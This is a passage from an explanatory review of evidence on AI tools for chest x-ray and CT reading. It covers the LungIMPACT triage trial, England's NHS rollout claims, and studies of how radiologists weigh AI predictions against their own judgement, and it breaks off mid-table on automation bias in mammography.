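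| Step | Alerts on | Alerts off | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Lung-cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
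| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

Reports arrived about 13 hours sooner, but none of the later steps became measurably faster, and cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly.

The typical wait for a CT scan was longer than the wait for a diagnosis because many of the 13,347 scans had nothing to do with the original x-ray. Counting only scans within 14 days removes most of those, but it also hides any effect on how many patients were scanned that soon. Slightly more patients had a scan within 14 days on alert days (3.4% against 3.0%, calculated from the published counts). This is at most weak evidence that the alerts led to more prompt scans, because it was not a planned outcome of the trial and was not accompanied by more or earlier cancer diagnoses.

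AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported a shorter time to CT in a 2024 interim analysis, but the full trial did not confirm this.

The trial was large, but only 558 patients had lung cancer, so its estimate of the effect on time to diagnosis is fairly imprecise. The data are consistent with a reduction of up to 17%, or about a week. It is hard to see how AI could have saved a week, though, since 13 hours is only about 1% of a 46-day wait.

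### Why earlier reports did not bring earlier diagnoses

According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the original plan was that staff might ask patients to wait at the hospital while they checked the AI's result, then send some for a CT scan the same day. But the median time to a report was 34 hours, so most patients had gone home before anyone read their x-ray. Only 88 patients had a same-day scan on alert days, compared with 84 on other days. England's recommended pathway calls for a scan within 72 hours of a suspicious x-ray, and the alerts barely changed how many patients got one (241 on alert days, 236 on other days).

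After the report, someone still has to contact the patient, book the scan, find a clinic appointment and arrange a meeting of specialists. Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, says in UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* that the bottleneck is "everything that happens next". The typical wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days in April 2025.

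An earlier trial without AI suggests that much larger time savings are possible. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which radiographers reported x-rays immediately and could send patients straight to CT, which changed patients' care as well as the order in which x-rays were read. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, but the trial included only 49 cancers, so the true saving could be much smaller.

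Two British before-and-after studies of chest x-ray AI also reported faster care. In a Scottish service, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, and in an English trust the time from x-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6. Both services reorganised their pathways when they introduced the AI, and the Scottish one also added a radiologist and administrative staff, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the AI.

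Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals in this setting should not use AI to reorder the queue, which seems right for queueing alone. They also suggest that comparing AI with no AI would probably show no meaningful difference in the time to CT. Their trial can't support that, because all the readers had the AI's marks, which could have prompted or prevented CT scans whether or not the queue was reordered.

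### Who was right when the AI and the report disagreed?

The AI and the final report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 x-rays (30.3%). Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994 (19%). The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 6,750 (23.9%), but this appears to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

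Most of the findings that needed action were for the patient's family doctor to handle. In 1,231 cases, the experts recommended further investigation for suspected lung cancer or a CT scan for a nodule, a small round spot that is sometimes an early tumour. Lung cancer was later confirmed in 284 of those cases.

The original reader had not necessarily missed these cancers. The researchers compared the AI and the report one finding at a time, so if the AI marked a nodule and the radiologist described a larger shadow, they could count as disagreeing even though both considered the x-ray suspicious. The AI and the reader disagreed about whether the x-ray was normal for only 75 of the trial's 558 lung cancers.

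On the x-rays they reviewed, the experts confirmed a third of the roughly 42,000 findings the AI had flagged, and only 18% of the nodules. These percentages do not measure the AI's overall accuracy, because the experts saw only cases with a disagreement. Staff told the researchers that they could dismiss most false marks quickly. The AI also missed 5,777 findings that the experts saw, though more than half were enlarged hearts or findings in a miscellaneous category.

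The cancer cases are a more reliable test, because a later diagnosis does not depend on an expert's opinion of the x-ray. In this table, "abnormal" means any abnormal finding, even one unrelated to the cancer.

| Final report | AI output | Patients with lung cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
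| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The AI flagged 53 patients with cancer whose reports were normal, and it missed 22 whose reports were abnormal. But it also raised many false alarms, and it may have marked the wrong place in some of the 53. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reader definitely made a mistake, and they have not finished analysing the group.

The 53 patients waited much longer for a diagnosis than those whom both the AI and the readers had flagged. Some of that delay would probably have happened anyway, because subtle tumours are harder to diagnose. But the readers had the AI's warning in every case. The warning could help only if they believed it, as with the arbitrators in the London breast-screening study. The AI's many false marks gave the readers good reason to be sceptical.

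### Do the AI's marks help readers find lung cancer?

LungIMPACT had no unaided readers, so it can't be used to answer this question. Earlier evidence comes from *AI-based improvement in lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, a 2021 reader study by Yoo, Lee and colleagues. It used 519 chest x-rays from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study of lung-cancer screening, taken from 98 patients with lung cancer and 196 without. Three residents and five attending radiologists (fully qualified specialists) read all the x-rays unaided, then again four weeks later with an AI program from Lunit.

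The residents found more of the visible cancers with AI. They recommended a CT scan for 70.2% of the patients with such cancers, up from 54.7% without AI. The more experienced attending radiologists found about the same number either way, but they raised fewer false alarms with AI.

This resembles the Singapore mammography study, in which residents gained more than consultants, and it has the same weakness that the unaided reading always came first. With only three residents, one unusually receptive reader could also change the result considerably. The study did not test anyone unaided afterwards.

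Nam and colleagues provided stronger evidence with a randomized trial among people having routine health check-ups. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* reports that radiologists using AI detected nodules that needed follow-up in 0.59% of people, compared with 0.25% for radiologists without it. They found malignant nodules in 0.15% of the AI group and none in the other group. This trial tested the AI's marks themselves, and they seem to have helped, although the number of cancers was very small.

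*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on a much larger study in Central and Eastern Europe. In it, 41 hospitals ran AI on 494,688 routine x-rays, selected 4,288 for follow-up and found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers. An external panel also reviewed the images the AI flagged. The study had no comparison group of similar patients whose x-rays were read in the ordinary way, so it cannot show how many of the 209 cancers the hospitals would have found anyway, or how many they found because of the panel's review. The chief technology officer of Carebot, a Czech AI company, presented the study.

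Accuracy also varies widely between products, so a good result for one program is little reason to trust another. Maiter and colleagues tested seven commercial programs, without radiologist input, on the same group of patients. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that their sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Some found more tumours than radiologists did, but often with many more false alarms. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* adds that the programs often flagged different patients.

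In a Japanese screening study, *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three AI programs each detected more suspected cancers than the human first readers. But the programs produced 65 to 147 false marks per 1,000 examinations, compared with two for the human readers.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested four commercial AI programs. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience, all residents according to Omnicuris (2026), read 1,861 x-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Each radiologist read the x-rays five times, once unaided and once with each program, with 14 days between sessions. They looked for fluid around the lungs, nodules, collapsed lungs, infiltrates (hazy areas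 that often mean infection) and masses in the middle of the chest.

None of the four programs consistently improved accuracy. Several pairings of reader and program were less accurate on nodules and fluid than the reader alone, because false positives increased. But three of the five readers worked faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. In some pairings, readers also asked senior colleagues for help less often.

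The researchers used the final clinical reports as the reference standard, along with CT findings where they had them. If a program marked a real nodule that the original radiologist had missed, and the patient had no CT scan, a reader who accepted the mark would have been counted as making a false positive. This could explain some of the apparent loss of accuracy. The gain in speed is also less certain than it looks, because people who read the same x-rays five times may get faster with or without AI, and the 14-day washout between readings was half what the FDA recommends. Five readers, four programs and five findings also make 100 possible comparisons, a few of which would look good or bad by chance.

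Speed and confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same. For example, if a radiologist reads 100 x-rays and the AI's answer matches their first impression on 90, the agreement makes the radiologist faster and more confident but changes none of those 90 answers. If the radiologist switches to the AI's answer on four of the other ten, correcting two mistakes and making two new ones, overall accuracy doesn't change. The agreement may not justify the extra confidence, because tumours that are hard for a person to see are often hard for the software to detect too.

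The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest x-rays in which AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The saving came from x-rays that the AI classified as normal, for which the average fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds, while reading time for x-rays with findings did not change. Spending less time on x-rays classified as normal is sensible when they really are normal, but it also means that a tumour the AI has missed gets a shorter look.

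The same review describes a study in which radiologists read faster and detected several findings better when they started from a draft report written by AI. Their reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and their sensitivity for one of those findings, a widened shadow in the middle of the chest, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the AI's developer.

When residents using AI ask for less help and spend less time on apparently normal x-rays, their own skill may be improving, or they may be leaving part of the work to the software. The Munich study compared aided readings with an unaided one, but it was not designed to measure whether unaided reading changed after months of using AI.

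### Lung-nodule reports before and after AI in Beijing

In *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed AI use for much longer, though on CT scans rather than x-rays. They sampled reports on 12,889 patients at two Beijing hospitals between April 2018 and March 2022. At both hospitals, a junior radiologist drafts the report and a senior one corrects it. They treated the senior's version as correct and counted how often the senior changed what the junior had written about nodules. Anzhen Hospital introduced AI in January 2019, and Changgung Hospital introduced a different product in June 2021.

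| Measure | Anzhen before | Anzhen after | Changgung before | Changgung after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a nodule in the final report | 39.3% | 55.2% | 46.2% | 53.5% |
| Nodule cases that juniors missed | 8.4% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| False positives by juniors | 2.4% | 9.8% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Juniors' agreement with seniors | 95.3% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 92.2% |

The abstract attaches the agreement figures, which it calls accuracy, to the wrong hospitals. The table here follows the detailed results.

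At Anzhen, juniors missed fewer nodules but reported many more nodules that their seniors then removed. At Changgung, the juniors' errors hardly changed. Seniors at both hospitals corrected descriptions of other lung changes about as often as before, so they had probably not just become stricter overall.

The fall in agreement can't be attributed to deskilling, because the study included no unaided reading after the AI was introduced. The agreement figures are also an unreliable measure of accuracy, because the seniors' reports served as the answer key and the seniors could see the AI's output too.

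The mix of patients changed as well. At Changgung, the share who came from the emergency room rose from 18% to 43%, and the share aged 55 or over fell from 63% to 44%. The period also included the COVID-19 pandemic.

At Anzhen, the juniors' agreement with seniors was 92.8% in the first year after the launch, 91.6% in the second and 93.9% in the third. Liu and colleagues suggest that the software improved and that radiologists learned to work with it. Either is possible, but the trend was not statistically significant, and even the third-year figure was below the 95.3% recorded before the launch.

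The rise in false positives at Anzhen fits the wider evidence on CT. A meta-analysis, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, found that AI helped readers detect more nodules. False positives also increased in four of the five studies that counted them per scan.

A different kind of triage may avoid some of this. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a simulation in which radiologists read only the CT scans that AI flagged. The recall rate fell from 22.1% to 20.8%, and the average reading time fell from 164 to 143 seconds. Using AI as an assistant on every scan did not achieve the same combination of benefits. But no human checks the unflagged scans for what the AI missed, as is also the case when AI clears low-risk mammograms alone.

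### The NHS rollout

On 10 June 2026, eleven weeks after the LungIMPACT results came out, the British government announced £20 million to bring chest x-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029. About half of the trusts already had it. The press release, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, calls the technology "proven". It claims that AI has given more than 4 million patients a faster lung-cancer diagnosis or all-clear, and that radiologists now analyse images in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days previously for the most complex cases.

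Neither claim comes with a comparison group. If the 4 million are all the patients whose x-rays went through the software, they would include people like those in LungIMPACT who had AI but no priority alerts, and who were diagnosed no later than the other patients. The second claim seems to compare an average for all images with an earlier figure for difficult ones. Even if reports on difficult cases do arrive four days sooner, patients may not be diagnosed sooner. The government also expects the tools to help more patients start treatment within 62 days of referral, but in LungIMPACT, faster reporting did not make treatment start sooner.

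LungIMPACT tested only the use of AI to order the queue, so it does not show that the whole rollout is a mistake. The government describes the software as a "second pair of eyes", meaning a detection aid, and Nam and colleagues' trial suggests that such an aid can find more cancers. But the evidence as a whole is much weaker than "proven" suggests. The programs differ too widely for the success of one to show that the others work, and the Munich readers became no more accurate with any of the four they used. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, had earlier found too little evidence to recommend any of these products for routine use.

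Some people quoted in the government's announcement were more cautious. Michelle Mitchell, chief executive of Cancer Research UK, said that AI could speed up diagnosis only with enough staff and capacity, and well-designed pathways. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, wanted doctors to lead the rollout and evidence to guide it.

More scanners may relieve part of the bottleneck that LungIMPACT found. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026), the NHS added 125 CT and MRI scanners between March 2024 and March 2026. If patients with a suspicious x-ray could have a CT scan before going home, a report 13 hours earlier might matter more than it did in the trial. Woznitza and colleagues suggest a pathway in which a person immediately checks each AI alert and, if they agree with it, the patient gets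 the scan and any other tests they need.

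## How do radiologists weigh the AI's opinion against their own?

A radiologist who checks an AI alert has to decide how much to believe it. Most of the studies described so far recorded only the final decision, such as whether to recall a woman, which hides much of the AI's influence. A radiologist who raises their estimate of the chance of a tumour from 5% to 20% after seeing the AI's output may still call the x-ray normal.

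In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists for their probability estimates, which let them compare how much the AI changed each radiologist's estimate with how much it should have.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. They read chest x-rays of 324 past Stanford patients. For each possible finding, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

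The experiment had four conditions: x-ray only, x-ray with AI, x-ray with clinical history, and x-ray with both. The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers trained on about 224,000 chest x-rays and published in 2019. It displayed a probability for each finding but did not mark the image. The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. This history can help radiologists interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a hazy patch in the lung could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

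Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three ways, because each has a different weakness:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition.
- The 33 VinMec radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it.

The VinMec readers moved towards the AI's predictions when they could see them, but not when they had only seen them in an earlier session. The two-week gaps between sessions therefore seem to have kept the earlier predictions from influencing later readings.

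Before starting, every participant saw 50 sample x-rays with the AI's predictions, read about its accuracy and passed a short quiz. Only 16% said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate, so distrust is unlikely to explain much of the results below.

To set the reference standard, five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York estimated the probability of each finding from the x-ray and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (hazy or white patches in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

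### What the AI and the clinical history changed

The table shows the average gap between a radiologist's probability estimate and the specialists' verdict, which counts as 0% or 100%. A smaller gap is better. The figures in the last three rows come from adding the published effects to the figure in the first row.

| Information on the screen | Average gap |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 22.6 points |
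| X-ray and AI | 22.9 points |
| X-ray and clinical history | 21.7 points |
| X-ray, AI and clinical history | 22.1 points |

Clinical history brought the radiologists about 4% closer to the specialists. The AI had no measurable effect on the gap between them, though the data are consistent with effects from an improvement of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.1. The trial's registration, Agarwal's *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), listed this gap as a main outcome for three groups of findings, and the AI did not measurably reduce it in any of them.

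The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. When they could see them, the probabilities they gave were about 18% closer to the AI's than when they couldn't, and they took 4% longer. Some participants could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus didn't make them more accurate.

The lack of improvement is surprising because the AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with a radiologist's reading reached 0.88, so each contained information that the other lacked.

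The AI's rank among radiologists depends heavily on the answer key, however. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai verdicts with the consensus of the other participants, the AI beat only 43 to 48% of radiologists. Neither key is clearly better. The Mount Sinai specialists were more expert, but there were only five of them, and a consensus of participants treats a mistake as correct if most of them make it. The AI's rank also varied by finding. It beat 89% of radiologists at spotting partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) but only 43% at spotting air around the lung (pneumothorax).

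The apparent benefit of clinical history is uncertain for a similar reason. The Mount Sinai specialists had the history too, so radiologists who saw it had the same information as the people who marked them. The history brought no improvement when radiologists were scored against the consensus of participants who had seen only the x-ray. The conclusion that AI did not help on average is more secure, because its effect on readers without the history ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.9 across six alternative ways of scoring.

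### When the AI was sure and when it was not

The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI put the chance of a finding below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction were closer to the specialists than those who didn't. Seeing uncertain predictions, between about 20% and 60%, made radiologists less accurate and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. Too few patients had predictions above that range to give a clear result.

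Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by how sure the radiologist had been without AI. The AI helped when the radiologist had been unsure and hurt when the radiologist had been confident that a finding was absent.

This second pattern is weaker evidence, because chance could produce some of it. Suppose a radiologist would rate the same healthy x-ray at 2% on one day and 10% on another. If the unaided reading is the 2% one, the case goes into the "confident" group, and the next reading will probably be worse with or without the AI. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids the problem, because that prediction does not depend on how the radiologist's readings vary from day to day.

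### Combining two opinions with Bayes' rule

Extra information should never make an ideal reader worse on average, because such a reader gives each piece exactly the weight it deserves. Bayes' rule specifies that weight. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The rule is:

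odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence turns up in patients with the finding than in patients without it.

Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, which is odds of 1/9. A radiologist looks at an x-ray and puts the chance at 30%, which is odds of 3/7. The likelihood ratio of the radiologist's reading is 3/7 divided by 1/9, or about 3.9. If the AI also gives 30% for the same x-ray, its prediction, taken by itself, has the same likelihood ratio.

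What should the radiologist now believe? It depends on how much of the AI's evidence is new.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's 30% | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As independent evidence | 1/9 × 27/7 × 27/7 = 81/49 | About 62% |
| As a repeat of what the radiologist already saw | 1/9 × 27/7 = 3/7 | 30% |

If the AI had examined something entirely separate, such as a blood sample, two mildly suspicious results would together be quite worrying, and the correct estimate would be 62%. If the AI has only responded to the same faint shadow that made the radiologist suspicious, its prediction adds no new evidence, and the estimate should stay at 30%.

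In practice, the AI and the radiologist look at the same image but don't notice exactly the same things. The right answer in a case like this will often lie between 30% and 62%, and the radiologist has no easy way of telling where.

### The two errors

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two opinions, using the cases that the same person had read with and without AI. Their best-fitting model is:

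log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds without AI + 0.26 × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction

The first error is automation neglect. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88, close to the full weight of 1, and gave the AI only 0.26. A prediction that by itself should multiply the odds by ten multiplied them by about 1.8. (Automation bias, the opposite error, would show up as a larger weight on the AI than on the radiologist's own reading.)

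Radiologists' other error is treating the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. The model above represents this error by using the likelihood ratio that the AI's prediction would have if the radiologist had not looked at the x-ray. Agarwal and colleagues also tried versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap between the two, but those fitted the data much worse.

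Automation neglect, or giving the AI's prediction too little weight, could not by itself have made the radiologists less accurate. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If the evidence changes their decision, it would have changed an ideal reader's decision too. Accuracy falls only when radiologists adjust too far or in the wrong direction, which can happen when they count the same evidence twice.

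In the example above, the model's weights would raise the radiologist's estimate from 30% to about 40%, even though the AI has only agreed with them. This helps explain why uncertain predictions did harm. Only about 15% of the findings in the experiment were present, so an AI prediction of 30% was still above the base rate. Radiologists who treated it as new evidence raised their estimates, often for healthy patients.

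Radiologists sometimes raise their estimate in response to the AI when they should lower it. Suppose the base rate is still 10%, but the radiologist finds the x-ray quite suspicious and puts the chance of disease at 60%. The AI again gives 30%. Taken alone, this points towards disease, because it is three times the base rate. But if the AI usually gives 70% or more when an x-ray looks this suspicious and the finding is really there, then 30% is a reason for doubt, and the radiologist should drop below 60%. The model's weights would instead raise the radiologist's estimate to 67%.

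Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, the overlap reversed the direction in which radiologists should have moved, and the AI took them 4.2 points further from the specialists. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap still moved radiologists in the right direction and not too far, and the AI brought them 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, the move was in the right direction but possibly too large, and radiologists ended up 3.2 points further away. Weighted by their shares, the three effects nearly cancel. Regression to the mean may have exaggerated all three, because the sorting again used the unaided reading.

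Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which does not fit the simpler explanation that they fear being sued. A radiologist who was reluctant to dismiss anything the AI suspected, for fear of a lawsuit, would raise their estimates but never lower them.

The two errors also partly offset each other. If radiologists have already taken much of the AI's evidence into account, they should give its prediction less than full weight, so the 0.26 overstates how dismissive they were. In the example with two opinions of 30%, their 40% might be about right.

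The evidence for automation neglect also depends on using the radiologists' probabilities uncorrected. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided readings for over- and underconfidence, radiologists gave the AI almost as much weight (0.60) as their own reading (0.64). The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the two still fitted best. The independence error is therefore better supported than automation neglect, although the comparison of models was not part of the registered plan.

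In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people check facts online with the help of AI predictions. Participants gave the AI too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they underrated the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Radiologists may behave differently, since checking facts online is a very different task.

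### Should the radiologist and the AI divide the cases?

If radiologists cannot combine the AI's opinion with their own, a hospital might do better to use the two separately. Agarwal and colleagues worked out whether each x-ray, given the AI's prediction, would be best read by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction.

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions helped radiologists, but the AI alone was even more accurate and took none of their time. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, especially if they couldn't see its prediction. Few cases are therefore best read by a radiologist using AI.

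How best to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how bad a miss is. Agarwal and colleagues priced a reading at $10 and inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is typically about half as bad as a miss. For airspace opacity, the AI would decide nearly every case if a miss cost less than $100, which is far too low for a serious disease. If a miss cost enough, radiologists would read 51% of the x-rays, mostly without AI, and the AI would decide the rest. This would be more accurate than having radiologists read everything, and it would save $4.90 per patient. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, far more cases would go to a radiologist using AI.

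As an account of this experiment, the conclusion is convincing. Several of its assumptions would be hard to meet in a hospital.

The calculation deals with one finding at a time. An AI may give a confident prediction that there is no airspace opacity but an uncertain one about a broken rib, so someone still has to look at the x-ray. Most of the time savings would disappear unless the AI could rule out every important finding at once. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works best when the referring doctor is clearly concerned about one condition.

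As in other schemes that let the AI clear images alone, nobody would catch mistakes the AI made with high confidence. The estimate of how often it makes them comes from 324 patients at Stanford, where researchers developed the program. It may not hold at other hospitals or for other products.

The radiologists might also read differently, as they might if AI removed the low-risk mammograms in breast screening. In the experiment, those reading without AI saw the full mix of easy and difficult cases. Under the proposed division, they would soon realise that they were only getting x-rays the AI was uncertain about, which would give them a hint about its predictions.

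The experiment also included only patients who had no earlier x-ray for comparison. In the London breast-screening study, earlier images were one of the main things the human readers had that the AI did not. With earlier images, radiologists might add more to the AI's prediction and have better reasons for overruling it.

The case for separation fails if the errors can be corrected. Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that one could try training people to combine several pieces of evidence, or training the AI to concentrate on what the radiologist is not already looking at, so that its opinion would be close to independent. The program might then be less accurate alone but more useful to the radiologist.

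Even without such changes, the advice to hide unsure predictions may not apply everywhere. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and show people its prediction on the rest, although showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. Both experiments therefore support leaving the confident cases to the AI, but they differ on whether people should see its predictions on the others.

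### Do experience and skill predict who gains?

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI on the two main findings. If a hospital knew in advance who would benefit, it could give the AI only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such a pattern in 140 of the same radiologists, using all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points, on a scale of 0 to 100. These effects are sizeable, because radiologists' average error without AI ranged only from about 6 to 14 points.

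Yu and colleagues found that none of three characteristics predicted which radiologists would gain from using AI: having more than six years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, or having used AI tools before. When they combined all three into one prediction, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09.

This seems to contradict the Singapore mammography study, in which residents gained more than consultants. But that study compared trainees with experts, whereas the participants here were all professional radiologists. Experience could matter much more during training than afterwards. The AI here also gave only probabilities, while the Singapore residents had a heat map that could point them to a tumour they had overlooked.

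Yu and colleagues also tested whether weaker radiologists gained more from AI. Regression to the mean complicates this test, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on the unaided cases will look weak and then seem much improved on the next reading, even if the AI didn't help. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit far more when they measured skill and improvement on the same cases (p < 0.001), but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate sets of cases. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

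The quality of the AI's prediction mattered more than these traits. When a prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by about 17 points, though this happened in only 371 of the assessments. Some of the difference may come from the x-rays themselves, since those the AI gets badly wrong may be unusual in other ways.

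### Does calibrated confidence make a difference?

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the question with data from all 227 radiologists. The data are in Collab-CXR, a public collection of about 2.7 million individual assessments. Martin examined whether a result from an earlier experiment also applied to experts. In that experiment, members of the public judged whether people in photographs were over 21. Participants with less ability gained more from AI, and among participants of similar ability, those with better-calibrated confidence gained more.

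By Martin's definition, a radiologist is well calibrated if their average confidence is close to the share of answers they get right. Suppose two radiologists are both right 88% of the time, but one is 90% confident on average and the other is 97% confident. The first has a better idea of how often they are wrong, and so may be more willing to take advice when they need it.

Across the 15 findings, accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. The table shows how much more or less radiologists gained from AI if they were one standard deviation above average in accuracy or calibration. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured these traits on different cases from those used to measure improvement.

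| Traits in the analysis | Radiologists | Higher unaided accuracy | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 227 | −0.34 points (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | 227 | | −0.01 points (p = 0.96) |
| Both together | 227 | −0.69 points (p = 0.005) | +0.49 points (p = 0.026) |
| Both together | 140 | −0.43 points (p = 0.195) | +0.34 points (p = 0.246) |

A radiologist's accuracy and calibration each predict much more when the analysis includes both. This is probably because accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated (the published figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.7). Accurate radiologists have less room to improve, but good calibration seems to help people use the AI, so the two effects partly or wholly cancel in an analysis of one trait alone.

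Yu and colleagues and Martin reached different conclusions about whether weaker radiologists gain more from AI because they asked different questions. Yu and colleagues found that unaided performance alone was a poor predictor of the benefit. Martin's result on that question was also not quite statistically significant, though in both papers the estimated gain was larger for weaker radiologists. Martin found a clearer effect of performance when comparing radiologists who were equally well calibrated, which Yu and colleagues did not attempt.

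The papers also measured performance differently. Yu and colleagues used the error in the radiologists' probabilities and the AUC, while Martin counted right and wrong answers. A radiologist who raises their probability from 45% to 55% for a finding that is present reduces their error only slightly, but changes a wrong answer into a right one.

The number of radiologists also matters. The last row of the table covers 140 radiologists, probably the same group that Yu and colleagues studied. Both estimates in that row are smaller than those for the full group and not statistically significant, but they have the same signs, and their margins of error include the full group's results. The two papers are therefore compatible, but because they analyse the same experiment, their agreement doesn't count as independent confirmation. Martin did not test experience, specialty or familiarity with AI,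 so that analysis does not affect Yu and colleagues' results on those factors.

Martin's finding about calibration is less secure than the one about accuracy. It was no longer statistically significant with another common measure of calibration (p = 0.24), or when the analysis used only readings with clinical history (p = 0.24), which radiologists normally have. The accuracy finding held in both checks. Martin did not preregister the analysis and is also an author of the earlier experiment.

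Even if both results are real, they would be of little use for choosing which radiologists should have the AI. A difference of about half a point is small compared with the variation in measured gains, which had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across cases. Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to measure each radiologist's response directly, by testing them with and without the AI on cases that resemble their own patients.

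## Do radiologists follow AI when it is wrong?

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average, but their error rose by about 17 points on the few findings where its prediction was far off. Mistakes that large are rare in an ordinary set of images, so researchers study them by inventing wrong advice or collecting cases that real software got wrong.

### Wrong BI-RADS categories

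*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how 27 radiologists responded to wrong suggestions from an AI. The radiologists believed they were using a new AI product, but it was simulated. For each of 50 mammograms, it suggested a BI-RADS category and showed a heat map. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

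The table shows how often readers chose the correct category. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the average years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Readers | Number | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
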